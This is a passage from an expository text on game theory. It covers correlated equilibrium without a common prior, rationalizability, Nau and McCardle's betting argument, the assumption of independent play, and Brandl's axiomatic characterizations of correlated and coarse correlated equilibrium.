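Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left holds the row player to at most 1. (Top, Left) is the only correlated equilibrium. But suppose the players choose among the four cells that use neither Top nor Left by watching events whose probabilities they disagree about. The row player thinks the cells worth 9 will occur two thirds of the time, and the column player thinks the same of the cells worth −9, so each expects to win 3. After either signal, the row player expects 3 from following the plan, 2 from Top and −3 from the remaining action, and the column player's position is similar. Both are acting rationally, although their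 expected winnings add up to 6 in a zero-sum game. An outsider could charge each of them 2 to play and be sure of making 4.

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that if rationality is common knowledge but priors may differ, players can choose any correlated rationalizable action, and only those. These are the actions that survive repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best response to any distribution over the others' remaining actions. Hellman notes that people often defend the common prior by claiming that "anything is possible" without it, but common knowledge of rationality still rules out the deleted actions.

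Brandenburger and Dekel prove that correlated rationalizability is equivalent to a posteriori equilibrium, a version of correlated equilibrium with personal priors in which players must respond optimally even to signals they had considered impossible. Without this requirement, a player could plan to use a dominated action after a signal to which they gave probability zero. The plan would not lower their own expected payoff, but an opponent who thought the signal likely might respond to it. An a posteriori equilibrium can be constructed using a mediator who recommends only rationalizable actions. Each such action is optimal under some belief, which the player adopts on hearing the recommendation. Since priors may differ, the players' beliefs do not have to be consistent with one another.

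How much common knowledge of rationality rules out depends on the game. In Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, it leaves only Top and Left, so it is enough to select the Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, it rules out no strategies.

Bernheim's three-by-three game, from the discussion of existence, shows how much difference a common prior can make. Its only correlated equilibrium is (Middle, Centre), yet all six actions are rationalizable. The row player can choose Top if they expect Right. The column player would choose Right if they expected Bottom, the row player would choose Bottom if they expected Left, and the column player would choose Left if they expected Top, where the chain began. Each choice is a best response that gives a payoff of 7 if the player's belief is correct, but the two players' payoffs never add up to more than 7, so their beliefs cannot both be correct.

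### Players whom an outsider cannot exploit

Nau and McCardle derive correlated equilibrium without assuming a common prior. They build on Bruno de Finetti's argument that rational people do not accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Someone who avoids all such combinations acts as if they had a probability distribution.

Nau and McCardle extend this to games by adding an outside observer who bets with the players. A player who chooses one action over another in effect accepts a bet that pays the difference between their payoffs. The observer decides how much to stake on each of these bets before seeing what the players do. Nau and McCardle then consider three increasingly strict standards:

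1. No player chooses an action that lets the observer win from that player for certain.
2. Players also avoid actions that would fail the first test once the observer has deleted the actions it rules out, and so on repeatedly.
3. The players never produce an outcome at which the observer wins from the group with bets that lose at no outcome.

The second standard allows exactly the correlated rationalizable actions. By the duality result described earlier, the third allows exactly the outcomes that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who meet the third standard act as if they had a common prior, so the common prior is derived rather than assumed.

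In Bernheim's game, all six actions meet the second standard, but only the middle ones meet the third, because of the bets on switching to the middle action. When both players choose outer actions, the observer takes 5 from one player and pays 2 to the other.

A critic could accept the second standard and reject the third. The player who expects to receive 2 has no obvious reason to care that the other loses 5. Nau and McCardle object that both players can reason this way only if each believes they can outguess the other. Whether such beliefs are irrational or merely overconfident is much the same question as whether rational players must share a prior. The argument also depends on everyone knowing the payoffs and on players valuing money linearly, so that the observer can add up gains and losses.

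The conclusion is weaker than Aumann's in that it restricts which outcomes can occur but does not require the players to settle on a particular equilibrium, or even to have precise probabilities. Nau and McCardle consider this an advantage. But in Chicken the standard permits all four outcomes, including the crash, because each has positive probability in the mixed equilibrium.

### Whether to assume independence

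Nau and McCardle also argue that game theorists should not assume players act independently. They adapt a three-player game from Aumann in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses l, c or r.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3: l | Player 3: c | Player 3: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Top, Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
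| Bottom, Left | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bottom, Right | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 3 |

If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, c is never a best response for player 3. For example, if both toss fair coins, c pays 1 on average and l pays 1.25. When player 3 doesn't play c, player 1 prefers Bottom and player 2 prefers Left, so every Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. But player 3 could announce c and let the other two choose together between Top-Left and Bottom-Right. As long as player 3 thinks each pair has probability at least 1/3, c is optimal, and everyone gets 2.

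Nau and McCardle think the independence assumption reflects players' freedom to vary their actions separately but leaves out the possibility that they do not want to. They also think players can usually communicate, because otherwise the players could not all have learned the rules and come to know that the others are rational. Including the conversation in the game leaves the same problem one step earlier, since the players must first agree on how to communicate.

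Even if the players never communicate, their actions can be correlated in someone else's mind. Aumann imagines that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school and that player 3 doesn't know what it teaches. Player 3 may then expect them to act alike without being able to predict what they will do.

Independence is more plausible in some settings than others. Brandenburger and Dekel associate it with a laboratory in which the players sit in separate rooms, learn the rules there, and have no correlation device outside the game's description. This setup addresses the objection about communication, although player 3 could still be unsure what the other two have in common. Aumann and Brandenburger consider independence dubious as an assumption about beliefs, but not necessarily as a conclusion, and they derive it in their theorem for three or more players.

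Brandenburger and Dekel also identify conditions under which a posteriori equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium. Any two players must have the same beliefs about a third, each player must think that the others act independently of one another, and private information must never change these beliefs. With two players, the first two conditions hold automatically, so the only remaining requirement is that neither player's private information changes their beliefs about what the other will do.

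### Brandl's axioms

In July 2026, Brandl published a different kind of argument. He considers rules that assign a set of acceptable joint distributions to every finite game and asks which rules treat different games coherently. All his results assume that the rule assigns at least one acceptable distribution to each game and that it is continuous: if a sequence of games converges and acceptable distributions for them converge, the limiting distribution must be acceptable in the limiting game. The remaining axioms are as follows.

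- **Consistency.** If a distribution is acceptable in two games with the same actions, it is acceptable when chance decides which of them the players face. This extends the principle that someone who would make the same choice in every possible case should make it before knowing which case applies.
- **Consequentialism.** If a player has two identical copies of an action, the mediator may divide the recommendations between them in a fixed ratio without affecting whether the distribution is acceptable. The strong version lets the ratio depend on what the others are told.
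- **Rationality.** The mediator never recommends a strictly dominated action. The weak version requires only that an action that dominates all of a player's others has positive probability.
- **Convexity.** Any mixture of acceptable distributions is acceptable, as when a mediator secretly tosses a coin to choose between two schemes.

| Axiom | Nash | Correlated | Coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
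| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequentialism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong consequentialism | No | No | Yes |
| Rationality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | No | Yes | Yes |

Brandl's first theorem is that correlated equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies consistency, consequentialism, rationality and convexity. The second is that coarse correlated equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies consistency, strong consequentialism, weak rationality and convexity. No rule satisfies consistency, strong consequentialism, rationality and convexity together.

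Both proofs first show that a rule satisfying the axioms must accept every correlated equilibrium. In the first theorem, Brandl then excludes other distributions by combining the game with a second one. Suppose a rule let the mediator in Chicken tell both drivers to swerve every time. In the second game, the column driver always gets 0, and the row driver gets 4 if both go Straight and 0 otherwise. Mutual swerving is an equilibrium of this game, so the rule must accept it there too. By consistency, the rule must also accept mutual swerving when a fair coin decides which game the drivers play. But the row driver's average payoffs from going Straight are then 3.5 against Swerve and 2 against Straight, compared with 3 and 1 from swerving. Accepting mutual swerving therefore contradicts rationality, because swerving is dominated for the row driver.

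The choice between the two versions of consequentialism depends on whether players learn from their recommendations. In Brandl's example from the section on correlated equilibrium, the row player wants to match the column player and has two copies of the first action. Suppose the mediator recommends copy one twice as often as copy two. The table shows what the row player can infer when the ratio is fixed and when it varies with the column player's recommendation.

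| Row player hears | Fixed ratio: chance that the column player plays the first action | Varying ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Copy two | 1/2 | 0 |

The row player is willing to follow either copy when the ratio is fixed, because both copies then carry the same information. If the ratio varies, "copy two" implies that a match is impossible, so a player who realizes this will disobey. Strong consequentialism requires the player to follow the recommendation anyway. This makes sense for a player who committed in advance or who ignores what the recommendation implies, but not for one who can still choose and updates their beliefs. Commitment also explains why weak rationality suits coarse correlated equilibrium, since a player who has committed to a scheme may accept an occasional dominated recommendation if the scheme as a whole is worthwhile.

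The axioms are less decisive between Nash and correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibrium fails only one condition of the first theorem, convexity. A defender of independent play can reject convexity because a secret coin toss between two schemes introduces correlation. Brandl also reports a 2024 proof with Felix Brandt that, if players must randomise independently, Nash equilibrium is the only rule that accepts something in every game and satisfies consistency, consequentialism and weak rationality. Similar standards of coherence therefore lead to either concept, depending on whether correlation is allowed from the start.

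Brandl leaves open whether either theorem needs continuity, whether the second needs convexity, and whether Nash and correlated equilibrium are the only rules that satisfy all the conditions of the first theorem other than convexity.
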